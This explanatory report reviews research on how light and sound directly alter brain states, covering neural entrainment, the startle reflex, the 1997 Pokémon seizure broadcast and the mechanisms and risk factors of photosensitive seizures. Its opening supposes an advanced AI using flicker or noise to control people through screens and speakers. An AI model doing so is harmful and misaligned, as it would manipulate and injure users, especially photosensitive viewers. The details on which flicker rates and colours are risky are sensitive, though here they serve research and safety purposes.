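# How far light and sound alone can control human brain states

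## What it means for a signal to change a brain directly

Light and sound can change the state of a person's brain without persuading the person of anything. Flashing light can set off epileptic seizures, as it did in hundreds of viewers of a Pokémon broadcast in 1997. It also makes most healthy people see patterns that are not there. A sudden bang makes nearly everyone flinch. Researchers have studied such effects for about a century, mostly to protect patients, look for treatments or learn how the brain works.

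An advanced AI that reached people through screens and loudspeakers could try to persuade them with arguments, but it could also choose light and sound for these direct effects on the brain. How much control would the direct effects give it?

### Direct effects and persuasion

A signal has a direct effect when its physical or perceptual features, such as brightness, colour, flicker rate, loudness or the abruptness of a sound, change the brain's state. Persuasion works through a message that the person understands and accepts. A seizure triggered by a strobe light is a clear example of a direct effect, since even a patient who knows exactly what strobes do may have one. A poster that convinces a smoker to quit works by persuasion. It would not work in a language the smoker cannot read, though nearly the same light would reach the eye.

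Many cases fall in between. A photograph of a snarling dog frightens viewers because they recognise the dog, so its content matters, but they don't evaluate a claim and then decide to be afraid. Music can move a listener to tears without asserting anything. Content and physical features can also both shape a single response. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, covers experiments in which a burst of noise made people blink. They blinked harder during frightening or violent films than during neutral or sad ones. Unpleasant slides and unpleasant music also strengthened the blink, though the music study had only 16 participants. The noise caused the blink directly, while the film, slides or music affected its strength. It seems fairest to treat directness as a matter of degree and ask how much of an effect would remain if the person did not interpret the signal's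 content.

### From the eye and ear to the cortex

Light falls on the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, where about 120 million rods and 5 million cones turn it into neural activity. This activity passes to the ganglion cells, whose fibres carry it out of the eye. Mankowska, Grzywinska and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* that some ganglion cells fire more while a light is on, some fall quiet and then fire when it goes off, and some fire both when it comes on and when it goes off. A flickering lamp therefore sets off fresh activity with each cycle.

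The fibres run to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, which is a mass of grey matter deep in the brain that passes sensory signals on to the cortex. From there the signal goes to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring neurons in the thalamus, and again in the cortex, so choosing where light falls in the eye roughly determines which patch of early visual cortex responds. Beyond that the signal divides. Mankowska and colleagues trace a fast pathway for brightness and motion, which conducts at about 40 metres a second, and a slower one for colour and form. Areas concerned with attention or decisions get the signal only after much more processing, which presumably makes them harder to steer from outside.

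Sound signals pass through more relays than visual signals on the way to the cortex. Three small bones in the middle ear amplify the vibrations of the eardrum about twentyfold and pass them to the cochlea, the fluid-filled organ of the inner ear. Nerve fibres carry the signal into the brainstem, up through the midbrain to the medial geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and then to the auditory cortex in the temporal lobe. Some reactions to sound start in the brainstem, before the cortex has processed the signal.

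### Brain rhythms and the instruments that record them

Large groups of neurons tend to swing together between being easy to excite and being hard to excite. A brain rhythm, or neural oscillation, is a regular series of such swings. Researchers sort rhythms by speed. Alpha rhythms run at about 8 to 13 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), and gamma activity starts at about 30 Hz.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, so it can follow the brain's response to a 40 Hz flicker cycle by cycle. It is much worse at showing where activity comes from, because signals from different sources add together before they reach an electrode. *Rhythmic stimulation elicits multiple, concurrent neural responses* (Griffiths, Duecker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 4 Hz flicker that produces a 4 Hz response in one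 region and an 8 Hz response in its neighbour. The electrode records a combined wave that matches neither response, and perhaps only one of the two affects what the person does. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of the electrical currents that produce these voltages, with similar timing.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), by contrast, tracks changes in blood oxygen and can locate activity to within a few millimetres. But blood responds over seconds, too slowly to show the single cycles of a rhythm. Nor can fMRI alone show what an active area does. Mankowska and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which frontal and parietal areas became more active while people watched a flickering point of light. The scans could not show whether those areas help to detect flicker or just become active when someone has a detection task to do. Neither instrument records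 what a person feels or believes, so researchers still have to ask people or watch what they do.

### An answer to every flash is not entrainment

When a light flashes ten times a second, a 10 Hz wave appears in the EEG. *Sustained neural rhythms reveal endogenous oscillations supporting speech perception* recounts that the neuroscientists Walter and Walter had already distinguished two explanations in 1949. The wave might be a "fusion of evoked responses giving an accidental appearance of rhythmicity", in which each flash evokes a brief response that dies away, and ten of them in a row look like a rhythm. Or the flashes might pull a rhythm that the brain was already producing into step with them. This is called entrainment, and Menétrey and Pascucci (2024), in *Spectral tuning and after-effects in neural entrainment*, liken it to pendulum clocks that synchronize with one another.

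Notbohm, Kurths and Herrmann (2016) point out in *Modification of Brain Oscillations via Rhythmic Light Stimulation Provides Evidence for Entrainment* that only entrainment would justify using flicker to manipulate the brain's own rhythms. A train of evoked responses just adds activity to whatever the brain was already doing.

One way to distinguish entrainment from a series of evoked responses is to stop the flashes and see whether the rhythm continues. In an experiment that Mankowska and colleagues cite, the effects of a 10 Hz flicker lasted about 300 milliseconds, or some three cycles, after it ended. In *The Involvement of Endogenous Neural Oscillations in the Processing of Rhythmic Input*, Zoefel, ten Oever and Sack (2018) count such lasting effects as evidence for entrainment, but they warn that the filters used in the analysis can make a signal appear to last longer than it did, and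 that one group looked for such an effect and found none. Another way is to use sounds too faint to evoke a measurable response. Zoefel and a colleague played tones at the edge of hearing, one every two seconds. Tones that listeners missed evoked no distinct response, yet when listeners missed three in a row, the EEG still rose and fell at the rate of the tones.

Zoefel and colleagues judged the evidence for entrainment sparse but growing. It seems strongest for slow rhythms. *No Evidence for Entrainment* (Duecker, Gutteling and colleagues, 2021) tested for it directly in the gamma range and found no evidence of it. The team showed people moving rings that make the visual cortex produce a strong gamma rhythm of its own, then flickered the rings at rates from 52 to 90 Hz. In the 22 people whose data they analysed, MEG showed a response that followed the flicker up to about 80 Hz, but the brain's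 own gamma rhythm did not shift its frequency or timing to match. The two seemed to come from separate places in the visual cortex. In a second condition, the cortex also followed the flicker of a patch whose average brightness matched the background, which made the flicker nearly invisible. So a signal can drive the cortex without the person noticing it, and without changing the cortex's own rhythm.

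In the latest experiments, Griffiths and colleagues, including two of the researchers from the 2021 experiment, tested 13 to 33 people in each of three experiments and found that flicker often produces a second response at twice its own rate. They think entrainment best explains this second response, though they do not consider the matter settled, and they leave open whether it explains the response at the flicker's own rate. The extra responses, which they call "neural side effects", also differ from person to person. With a 20 Hz flicker, some people responded strongly at 40 Hz and others at 60 Hz, so choosing a flicker rate does not amount to choosing a brain rhythm. For sound, *Auditory neural entrainment*, a 2026 review, similarly distinguishes a response to a stimulus from the activation of a chosen target in the brain, and both from any benefit to a patient.

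### Four measures, and a loud noise

Effects as different as a seizure and a flinch can be compared on four measures. Reach is the share of people in whom a signal produces the effect. Strength is the size of the change in brain state. Precision is how much control the sender has over which state results, and persistence is how long the effect lasts after the signal stops.

A sound sets off the startle reflex mainly by starting abruptly. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, 60 decibels, about the level of conversation, can be enough if the onset is near-instant. *Analysis of the Startle Response to Flashbang Grenades* (Madhavan and Srinivasan, 2018), a study for the US military, describes a short path from the first auditory station in the brainstem to a neighbouring network of neurons and down to the spinal cord. Researchers worked out this path largely in rats.

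Loud sounds startle nearly everyone, though the exact share depends on what counts as a startle. In *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles*, researchers played a 116-decibel sound and recorded from a muscle at the side of the neck. Eleven of 12 people startled at least once, but the muscle responded in only 56 of 120 trials, and a shoulder muscle responded in 8 of 15 people. In *Does the StartReact Effect Apply to First-Trial Reactive Movements?*, all but one participant showed the neck response to the first loud sound. Sweating is a more sensitive sign. In *Habituation of the electrodermal response*, 95-decibel bursts changed every participant's skin conductance. These studies used small groups of volunteers, but their results agree fairly well.

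The startle effect is moderately strong. The eyes shut, the neck and trunk bend and the elbows flex, and then blood pressure rises and the pupils widen, according to *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders*, a clinical review. People differ widely in how hard they startle. Poli and Angrilli (2015), in *Greater general startle reflex is associated with greater anxiety levels*, tested 111 young women and found that the more anxious ones tended to blink harder. However, the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and it appeared only in the left eye.

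The noise gives the sender imprecise control, because the sender can choose only the flinch. The sender can time it to within a fraction of a second and make it more likely with a louder sound. *A broadband acoustic stimulus is more likely than a pure tone* found that a burst of noise also works more often than a pure tone. The slower reaction that follows, in which people turn towards the source and work out what happened, has no fixed pattern. Madhavan and Srinivasan note that some people laugh, while others get up and head for the exit.

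The effect is also brief. The slower reaction is usually over within about ten seconds, and the reflex weakens with repetition. *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence* found a startle response in the neck muscle in 56 per cent of trials in the first block and 13 per cent in the fourth. Training seems to have less effect on the reaction to the first burst of sound. *More Meditation, Less Habituation?* (Antonova, Chadwick and Kumari, 2015) compared 24 experienced Buddhist meditators with 12 people who had never meditated. Everyone had heard two sample bursts and knew what to expect, yet the meditators' first reaction was no smaller than the others'. The most intensive meditators continued reacting for longer. An earlier study of a single Tibetan monk did find a weaker first reaction while he meditated, so practice may have some effect on the reflex.

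### Lower and upper bounds

A documented case sets a lower bound on control by showing that at least that much is possible. It doesn't rule out stronger effects, because nobody has tried every sound or every pattern of light. To establish an upper bound, a level that control cannot exceed, researchers have to explain why stronger effects cannot happen, for instance because the neurons along the path cannot follow a faster signal. Failed attempts to produce a stronger effect are also evidence of a limit, and they are better evidence when people have searched hard and in many different ways.

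An upper limit on human vision measured with one kind of display need not hold for another. Researchers usually put the rate above which a flickering light looks steady somewhere between 50 and 90 Hz, but Mankowska and colleagues cite work in which people could tell flicker from steady light at 500 Hz. The researchers behind that work attributed the result to rapid, unconscious eye movements along the edges of the projected image.

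## The 1997 Pokémon broadcast

At 6.30 in the evening on Tuesday, 16 December 1997, 37 Japanese television stations showed the 38th episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*. About twenty minutes in, the character Pikachu destroys some missiles, and the animators drew the explosion by switching the screen rapidly between red and blue. Emergency calls began almost at once, and ambulances took 685 people to hospital. As far as anyone knows, no other broadcast has caused so many seizures.

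### Four seconds of red and blue

The film ran at 24 frames a second and alternated between red and blue with every frame, so each colour appeared 12 times a second. Most accounts put the longest stretch of flashing at about four seconds, though *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, a report on two young patients, gives six.

Japanese animators call this technique "paka-paka" and use it to make a scene stand out. *Pokémon Story* (Hatakeyama and Kubo, 2000), a history of the franchise co-written by one of its producers, takes its figures on the episode from a 165-page report that the network TV Tokyo issued a year after the broadcast. The network's investigators counted 25 passages of paka-paka, strobe effects or very quick cuts lasting a second or more, compared with an average of 7.6 in the 37 earlier episodes. But none of the earlier episodes had flickered the entire background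 between red and blue, and red flicker provokes seizures more readily than white or blue.

*Pokemon on the Brain*, a University of Washington page, lists viewers' symptoms as blurred vision, headache, dizziness and nausea, with convulsions and loss of consciousness in the worst cases. Many of the children recovered in the ambulance, but two patients stayed in hospital for more than two weeks.

Most people who saw the scene noticed nothing. Hatakeyama and Kubo describe a TV Tokyo employee who phoned home that evening to ask his children how the episode had been. They had watched it and had no idea why he was asking. A freelance producer who had seen the episode many times during the voice recording, and again when it aired, could not think which scene had caused the problem.

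There is little evidence for the second wave of victims that many accounts describe. Radford (2012), in *The Pokémon Panic of 1997*, writes that several stations replayed the flashing sequence in their news coverage and that more children fell ill, though nobody knows how many. The *"Cyber Soldier Porygon" Rumor Guide* on the fan site Dogasu's Backpack traces the claim to single sentences in Reuters, CNN and BBC reports, none of which gives a station, a programme or a number of children. Every Japanese bulletin the site's author found showed the scene as a series of still images. Hatakeyama and Kubo also report that TV Tokyo refused other broadcasters' requests for the footage that night. Recordings of the first bulletins have not surfaced, so the replays remain possible.

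The episode also seems to have affected a few people who watched it on videotape. The same fan site cites a Japanese page reporting that a 42-year-old man and a 15-year-old boy lost consciousness after doing so.

### How many people, and out of how many

The figure of 685 comes from a survey by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, which counted 310 male and 375 female patients. TV Tokyo knew of about 750 children who went to hospital, perhaps because its count included some whose parents had driven them there. Figures for hospital admissions range from TV Tokyo's 135 to 208, and medical papers usually give about 150.

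None of these figures is a count of seizures. *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays or Virtual Reality* (2020), a review of the risks to children, assumes for the sake of argument that only the 150 admitted patients had true seizures, which is probably too low. It also cites a study in Aichi prefecture by Takada and colleagues, who concluded that 98 per cent of the children who came to hospital there with symptoms had had a seizure. If that share held nationwide, the total would be about 670. Nobody seems to have checked every case, so the true number is probably between 150 and 670, and the Aichi result suggests it is nearer 670.

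The size of the audience is just as uncertain. The review assumes that 7 million children were watching. Sheets, in *How Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997*, gives 4.6 million households, and TV Tokyo's own researchers estimated 3.45 million children aged 4 to 12. The choice changes the rate by a factor of two:

| Audience estimate | If all 685 hospital cases count | If only the 150 admitted count |
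|---|---|---|
| 7 million children | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4.6 million households | 1 in 6,700 households | 1 in 31,000 households |
| 3.45 million children aged 4 to 12 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

The last row overstates the rate because it counts teenagers among the patients but not among the viewers, and children aged 11 to 15 were the most likely to fall ill. The household figure is hard to use without knowing how many people watched each set. Takada and colleagues put the rate in a single prefecture at 0.02 per cent of children, or 1 in 5,000. A fair estimate seems to be that the broadcast caused seizures in between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 young viewers.

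Milder complaints were far more common. The Ministry of Health and Welfare surveyed schoolchildren aged 6 to 18, and of the 9,209 who answered, 4,026 had watched the episode. Its report found that 10.4 per cent of viewers had some symptom, or about 420 children if that percentage comes from the same survey. A follow-up survey in Saitama prefecture found symptoms such as headache and dizziness in about 1 child in 20.

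If 10.4 per cent of all 7 million viewers had symptoms, that would be more than 700,000 people, or roughly a thousand for each one who went to hospital. The survey hardly supports such a large estimate. The ministry set up its research team two days after the broadcast and published the results in April, so the children answered after newspapers had widely reported that the programme made people ill. Some children have a headache on any given evening, and without a comparison group who had watched something else, the survey can't separate those headaches from the ones that the flashing caused.

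### Who fell ill, and what happened to them later

In the Aichi study, 76 per cent of the patients were having their first seizure, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* (Hayashi, Miura and colleagues, 2018). Most of the seizures were tonic-clonic, the kind in which a person loses consciousness, stiffens and then jerks.

These people had photosensitivity, a tendency of the brain to react abnormally to flashing light, patterns or changes of colour. When it leads to repeated seizures, doctors call it photosensitive epilepsy. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) reports that it peaks between the ages of 7 and 19 and is more frequent in girls. The 1997 patients fit that description fairly well, though the oldest was 58.

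Ishida and colleagues described four of the patients in detail in 1998. According to their abstract, reprinted in Discover, all four had their seizures at around 6.50 p.m., when the red and blue flashes were on the screen.

For *A comparison survey of seizures and other symptoms of Pokemon phenomenon* (2002), Furusho, Suzuki and colleagues questioned children who visited 14 paediatric clinics for unrelated reasons in the two months after the broadcast. *Pokemon Phenomenon and Seizures* (2003), a summary of the study, reports 67 affected children. Of these, 28 had symptoms such as headache, nausea or blurred vision, and 29 had similar or milder symptoms that came on later and resembled motion sickness. That leaves about ten with seizures.

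Eighty per cent of the children with seizures had a personal or family history of seizures, against 29 per cent and 27 per cent in the groups with milder symptoms. This difference suggests that an inherited tendency distinguished the children with seizures from the rest. The 80 per cent includes children whose only history was a relative's seizure, so it is consistent with the finding that most patients in Aichi were having their first seizure. Compared with children who felt nothing, the affected children had more often been concentrating on the programme, sitting close to the screen and watching in a dim room.

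The clinic survey is an unreliable measure of how common the seizures were. Its percentages imply that it included about 1,075 viewers. Nearly 1 per cent of them had a seizure, about fifty times the rate in Aichi. Families took part voluntarily, and parents whose child had fallen ill were presumably more likely to respond.

Most patients followed after the broadcast had no further seizures. Yoshiko Ishiguro and colleagues followed 103 patients for three years and published the results in *Epilepsia* in 2004. Twenty-five of them had had seizures before the broadcast. Afterwards, 22 per cent of the 103, or about 23 people, had further seizures, and in 15 of these people something they saw had triggered the seizure. *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays or Virtual Reality* reports that Okumura and colleagues found a recurrence in 27 per cent within five years.

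About three-quarters of the patients had no further seizures during these studies, though some may have avoided them by taking medication or learning to stay away from flashing screens. People with photosensitivity would be expected to have some seizures anyway, so the later seizures in the remaining patients do not show that four seconds of flicker had changed their brains. The seizures during the broadcast passed quickly, and the studies contain no evidence that the flicker caused a lasting illness.

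### The case for mass psychogenic illness

In *Pokémon Contagion* (2001), Radford and Bartholomew argued that photosensitive epilepsy could explain only a minuscule fraction of the illnesses, which by their count affected more than 12,000 children. They attributed most cases to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety and suggestion spread real symptoms through a group without a physical cause. On their account, a small number of genuine seizures led to dramatic news reports, which frightened other children into feeling ill. In *Cartoon Seizures*, Radford added that the first accounts of thousands of victims appeared only after the media coverage, when children had also had a chance to talk at school.

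Within days of the broadcast, the psychologist Rika Kayama had suggested either photosensitive epilepsy or "group hysterics" as the cause, according to SME's news report *Japan Kids' Cartoon Triggers Seizures*. If Radford and Bartholomew are right about most of the cases, most of the children who fell ill were reacting to a story about the flashes rather than directly to the flashes.

The timing makes this very unlikely for the people who went to hospital. Radford himself reports that 618 children, 90 per cent of the final 685, had been taken there by 7.30. Hatakeyama and Kubo put the first news report at 8 o'clock, and another chronology puts it just before 10. The figure of 618 warrants a little caution because TV Tokyo was still reporting at 11 that about 200 people had gone to hospital. Presumably the fire agency worked out the higher number later from its records.

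But other evidence also suggests that the flashes caused the seizures. By 8.30 a doctor had rung the network about five children with convulsions, all of whom had been watching *Pokémon*. They had fallen ill in their own homes, so they are unlikely to have influenced one another. The seizures of Ishida's four patients coincided with the flashes.

Science-Based Medicine's *How to Approach Psychogenic Symptoms* describes the incident as mass hysteria and dates most cases to later viewings, after the story was widely known. That does not fit the ambulance figures. The article also mentions a survey in which about 15 per cent of the children with symptoms reported seizures. The survey by Furusho and colleagues found the same proportion, ten out of 67, but those children were visiting a clinic for another reason. Among children who went to hospital in Aichi, the proportion with seizures was 98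 per cent.

EEG recordings offer a second test. To check for photosensitivity, doctors flash a lamp at the patient and watch for a photoparoxysmal response, a burst of abnormal discharges that can occur with or without a seizure. In one Japanese series of 76 people, 35 had abnormal discharges in a routine recording, another 18 had them only when the lamp flashed, and the remaining 23 had none.

At least 18 of the 76, or 24 per cent, therefore had a photoparoxysmal response. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* puts the share in the general population at 0.3 to 8 per cent. A frightening news report would not produce that difference. However, doctors were probably more likely to order an EEG for patients whose symptoms looked like seizures. The recordings also don't prove that each of these people had a seizure that night, and a normal recording doesn't rule one out.

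Radford and Bartholomew's argument is stronger for the thousands of children who never went to hospital. Those reports came after the news, and nobody recorded the children's EEGs that night. Suggestion might explain cases like the 29 children in the clinic survey whose symptoms came on late.

Yet suggestion does not fully explain the milder symptoms either. The affected children had sat closer to the screen and in darker rooms, which would strengthen a direct effect of the light but should have little effect on symptoms caused by suggestion. However, parents gave their answers after the event, and those with a sick child may have searched their memories harder for a cause. Many children may also have simply found the flashing unpleasant, since a glaring screen can cause a headache in someone without epilepsy or hysteria.

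The ministry's researchers concluded in April 1998 that the strong red and blue flashing had caused the symptoms. That conclusion looks sound for the seizures but is partly a guess for the 10.4 per cent. The broadcast could have directly caused mild symptoms in almost a tenth of its viewers, or affected hardly anyone beyond those who went to hospital.

### Smaller incidents before and after

In 1993 three British viewers had seizures while watching a television commercial for instant noodles. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* mentions the incident in its account of how broadcasting rules arose. In 2007 the organisers of the London Olympics withdrew part of an animated film promoting the Games' logo after reports of seizures among viewers. Strzelecka, Mazurkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, date the Olympic incident to the 2012 Games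 and do not give the number of cases.

Japan had also had a warning in March 1997, nine months before the *Pokémon* episode, when four children fell ill while watching a cartoon on the public broadcaster NHK and one was hospitalised. NHK disclosed this only on the day after the *Pokémon* broadcast, and then apologised for not having investigated the cause at the time. Hatakeyama and Kubo suspect that TV Tokyo would also have kept quiet if fewer than ten of its viewers had fallen ill.

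Such cases are easy to miss because a family whose child has a seizure in front of the television has little reason to blame the programme unless other families report the same thing on the same night. The small numbers in the other incidents may therefore be due as much to under-reporting as to weaker images, so they can't be used to measure how much weaker those images were.

The *Pokémon* audience was large enough to reveal photosensitivity that ordinary medicine had no way to count. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* points out that a person can be photosensitive for years without seeing an image that triggers a seizure. *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (2005), a review for the Epilepsy Foundation of America, estimates that light causes seizures in about 1 in 4,000 people aged 5 to 24. That is close to the rate in Aichi, but the two groups only partly overlap,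 because three-quarters of the Aichi patients had never had a seizure before the broadcast and would not have been in anyone's records.

Laboratory tests would not have picked them out either. In one survey, 1.3 per cent of healthy schoolboys showed a photoparoxysmal response. If the same share applied to all 7 million viewers, about 90,000 would have had it, and fewer than one in a hundred of those went to hospital. The broadcast gives only a lower bound on how many people a flashing image could affect, because the flashing lasted a few seconds, people watched it on ordinary television sets at ordinary distances, and nobody had designed it to cause harm. A longer or brighter sequence on a larger screen might have affected more of the 90,000.

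The animators wanted an exciting explosion, the advertisers wanted to sell noodles, and the Olympic organisers wanted people to like a logo. In each case the flashing caused seizures in a few viewers, regardless of what the pictures meant. The *Pokémon* broadcast determined almost to the minute when the seizures happened, but its makers could not choose who would have one or produce a different brain state instead.

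## How flicker sets off a seizure

The flashing explosion in the *Pokémon* episode must have excited the visual cortex of almost everyone watching, yet only a few hundred people had seizures. *Visually sensitive seizures*, a review for the Epilepsy Foundation by Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022), describes the mechanisms of these seizures as largely unknown. Still, the research supports a rough sequence. First, flicker or stripes excite a large enough area of visual cortex, and the neurons there fire in step. Then the inhibition that normally limits such a response fails, and abnormal activity spreads to other parts of the brain.

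### From a strong response to an abnormal one

Fisher and colleagues infer that abnormal discharges start when synchronised activity in one or both hemispheres exceeds a critical area of cortex, which differs from person to person. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (Hibbard, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the risk from stripes rises linearly with the area of visual cortex they stimulate. Photosensitive people may also start closer to the limit. In *Photosensitive epilepsy studied by functional magnetic resonance imaging and magnetic resonance spectroscopy*, flashes activated a larger area of visual cortex in nine patients than in 12 healthy people, even when the patients had no abnormal discharge.

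A large brain response is not enough to set off a seizure. Some drifting stripes are unpleasant to look at and produce a big change in the brain's blood oxygen, but they do not provoke seizures. Fisher and colleagues think this is because the neurons do not all respond at the same moment. Flicker makes many neurons fire together.

In 2003, Parra and colleagues looked for this synchrony in gamma activity just before a photoparoxysmal response, the abnormal EEG discharges that flashes can evoke. Gamma activity was more tightly synchronised in 10 patients who have this response than in 8 people who don't. The discharges can't have caused the extra synchrony, because it came before them. However, the study was small.

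Gamma activity may also explain why some images can trigger seizures without flickering. In 2017, Hermes, Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Winawer reviewed recordings from healthy visual cortex and distinguished a true gamma rhythm, which has a narrow peak at one frequency, from a general increase in fast activity. They concluded that the images that produce the rhythm are also the most likely to trigger seizures, according to Medical Xpress' *Why some images trigger seizures* (2017). Other responses, such as neurons' overall firing rate, did not show this link. High-contrast stripes produce a strong rhythm, and crossing them with other stripes to make a plaid weakens it. *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations*, which used electrodes implanted in three people, offers a reason. In its model, the rhythm grows with contrast, and grows further when the contrast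 is concentrated in one orientation, as in plain stripes.

It remains unclear whether the gamma rhythm helps cause the discharge. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception* points out that the rhythm might instead be part of a brain response that acts to prevent one. The 2017 proposal therefore seems more useful for predicting which images are risky than for explaining how a seizure begins.

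The evidence that the visual cortex fails to limit its response is more direct. In a healthy visual cortex, the response to a pattern grows with contrast and then levels off, an adjustment known as contrast gain control. In 2000, Porciatti and colleagues tested this in 11 photosensitive patients by recording their EEG responses to patterns of varying contrast. With black-and-white patterns that changed at low or medium rates, gain control was absent or severely impaired. With fast patterns, or with red and green of equal brightness, the responses were much closer to normal. Impaired gain control therefore explains seizures from black-and-white patterns better than it explains seizures from colour flicker, including the *Pokémon* cases.

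Other tests suggest that the visual cortex of photosensitive people is too easily excited. When researchers apply weak magnetic pulses to the back of the head, photosensitive patients are more likely than other people with epilepsy to see spots of light. Fisher and colleagues also mention computer models of the visual cortex in which a strong stimulus produces "winner takes all" behaviour when inhibitory connections are weakened.

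A recent experiment complicates the role of synchrony. In *Altered cortical synchronization in photosensitive idiopathic generalized epilepsy*, Benedetto, Steinwurzel and colleagues (2026) showed three-second trains of flashes to 15 patients and 21 healthy people. The patients responded more strongly, but the timing of their responses varied more from one train to the next. This does not rule out excessive synchrony during a discharge, because the team discarded trials with abnormal discharges. It also measured consistency across trials at a single electrode, not how closely neurons fire together at one moment. Twelve of the patients were taking antiseizure drugs, and an earlier study of patients who took none found more consistent timing than in healthy people. Benedetto and colleagues suggest that strong but unsteady activity may be an early stage that longer or more intense flicker could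 turn into a discharge.

The discharge then has to spread. Fisher and colleagues describe a series of brain scans in which it reached the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, in all six people tested. That may be why flashes so often make patients jerk. In later work by the same group, the thalamus became involved only when a full tonic-clonic seizure followed. Some baboons from Senegal naturally have a form of the condition, and sunlight flashing off rippling leaves can make them jerk and fall out of trees. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials* (Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher, 2025) reports that surgically removing both occipital lobes, where the visual cortex lies, eliminated the animals' discharges.

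### Why some flashes and patterns are riskier

Flicker rate matters because the visual cortex responds more strongly to some rates than others. *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), the Epilepsy Foundation's latest consensus, advises designers to avoid bright flashing between 10 and 20 Hz. Healthy people also find flicker near the top of that range the most uncomfortable. In *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, a study of 31 Chinese children, 65 per cent of the abnormal responses came at 10 to 20 Hz. That figure exaggerates the peak a little, because 6 of the 16 rates tested fell in this range. Some patients react to much faster flicker. When Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité tested people with a history of light-induced seizures, 59 per cent had abnormal discharges in front of a television that refreshed 50 times a second, compared with 29 per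 cent at 100 times a second.

A flash excites the cortex by changing the brightness, so a steady bright light is much less of a problem. Parra and colleagues greatly reduced abnormal responses by narrowing the gap between the brightest and darkest moments of a sequence, with little effect on how the pictures looked. Dark glasses also reduce the change in brightness. Lenses that blocked 80 per cent of the light suppressed the response in 77 per cent of cases.

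A flashing light that fills more of the field of view excites more of the visual cortex, so sitting further from a screen helps prevent seizures. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the flashing lights of police cars rarely cause seizures because they rarely take up much of the view.

Saturated red has an unusually strong effect. *The gamma response to colour hue in humans* cites experiments by Parra and colleagues in which flicker between red and blue, or red and green, evoked far more abnormal discharges than flicker between blue and green. Its own recordings showed a similar pattern in gamma responses to colour, although the colours changed much more slowly. Hibbard and colleagues suggest that red may have this effect because it is fairly rare in natural scenes. But they also report that red produces a weaker gamma response than black-and-white stripes do, so gamma activity can't be the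 whole explanation.

Takahashi found evidence for two separate routes, one that depends on deep red light and another that depends on the amount of light of any colour. Filters designed to block only one route failed in about half of the test cases. Filters designed to block both routes suppressed the response in 90 per cent.

Doctors first described seizures from stripes in 1953, in a boy who had them while gazing at curtains or his father's tie. Regular, high-contrast stripes of medium width carry the most risk. Natural scenes spread their contrast over many scales, and the visual system seems to have adapted to process such scenes with little activity. Regular stripes concentrate contrast at a scale the visual system is very sensitive to, so they produce an unusually large response. Stripes affect fewer patients than flashes do. Among 163 people with a history of light-induced seizures,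 85 per cent had abnormal discharges in response to flashes and 44 per cent in response to patterns.

Light that enters both eyes is riskier than light that enters one, presumably because many neurons in the visual cortex combine signals from the two eyes. Covering one eye with a hand can therefore prevent a seizure. Shutting both eyes is a poor substitute, since bright light passes through the lids and spreads across the retina. The act of shutting them may even increase the risk. In the Chinese study, 84 per cent of the children had an abnormal response when they closed their eyes as the flashes began, compared with 42 per cent when they kept them open and 35 per cent when their eyes were already shut.

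### An abnormal EEG is not a seizure

A photoparoxysmal response is a pattern in an EEG recording. A seizure also changes what a person does or experiences, for example by making the limbs jerk or interrupting awareness. Of the 31 children in the Chinese study, 13 had visible seizures during the test and 18 had only the abnormal EEG.

The 13 seizures also took different forms. Four children had brief muscle jerks, three had absences (staring and not responding), and the rest had other types. The kind of seizure seems to depend at least as much on the viewer's brain as on the light.

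Laboratory tests can't show how many responses would turn into seizures if the flashing went on, as it could during a television programme, because technicians normally stop the lamp as soon as abnormal discharges appear. In the Chinese study they stopped it after one second. In a national survey of EEG tests in the United Kingdom, 0.7 per cent of people had a seizure of some kind during the flashes, but only two people, or 0.04 per cent, had a tonic-clonic seizure.

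Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher reject a sharp distinction between the response and a seizure, and regard the response as a subtle seizure. They cite an experiment in which every child was slower to make a simple movement during discharges that caused no visible symptoms. In another study, observers saw physical signs in 72 per cent of 36 patients during responses lasting half a second to three seconds. Only about half of the patients noticed their own jerks.

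These results show that a response can impair someone who looks well, which could matter if that person is driving. But the second study included only people with epilepsy, as do the drug trials for which the two researchers use the response as a substitute for seizures. Healthy people can have the response in a test without ever having a known seizure, so for them it seems better to treat it as a sign of susceptibility.

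### Who is susceptible

The usual estimate that about 1 person in 4,000 has light-induced seizures comes from English studies in the 1990s. The true figure may be higher, because brief absences and small jerks are easy to miss. If 0.3 to 8 per cent of people have the photoparoxysmal response, it is 12 to 320 times as common as the seizures.

Much of this uncertainty arises because studies tested different groups of people. Air forces that screened applicants, mostly healthy young adults, found abnormal discharges in 0.35 to 2.4 per cent of them. A study of 743 healthy children found a photoparoxysmal response in 8.3 per cent. The definition has also changed. Doctors now regard small spikes that stay at the back of the head and stop with the flashes as normal, so older and newer studies may not have counted the same thing.

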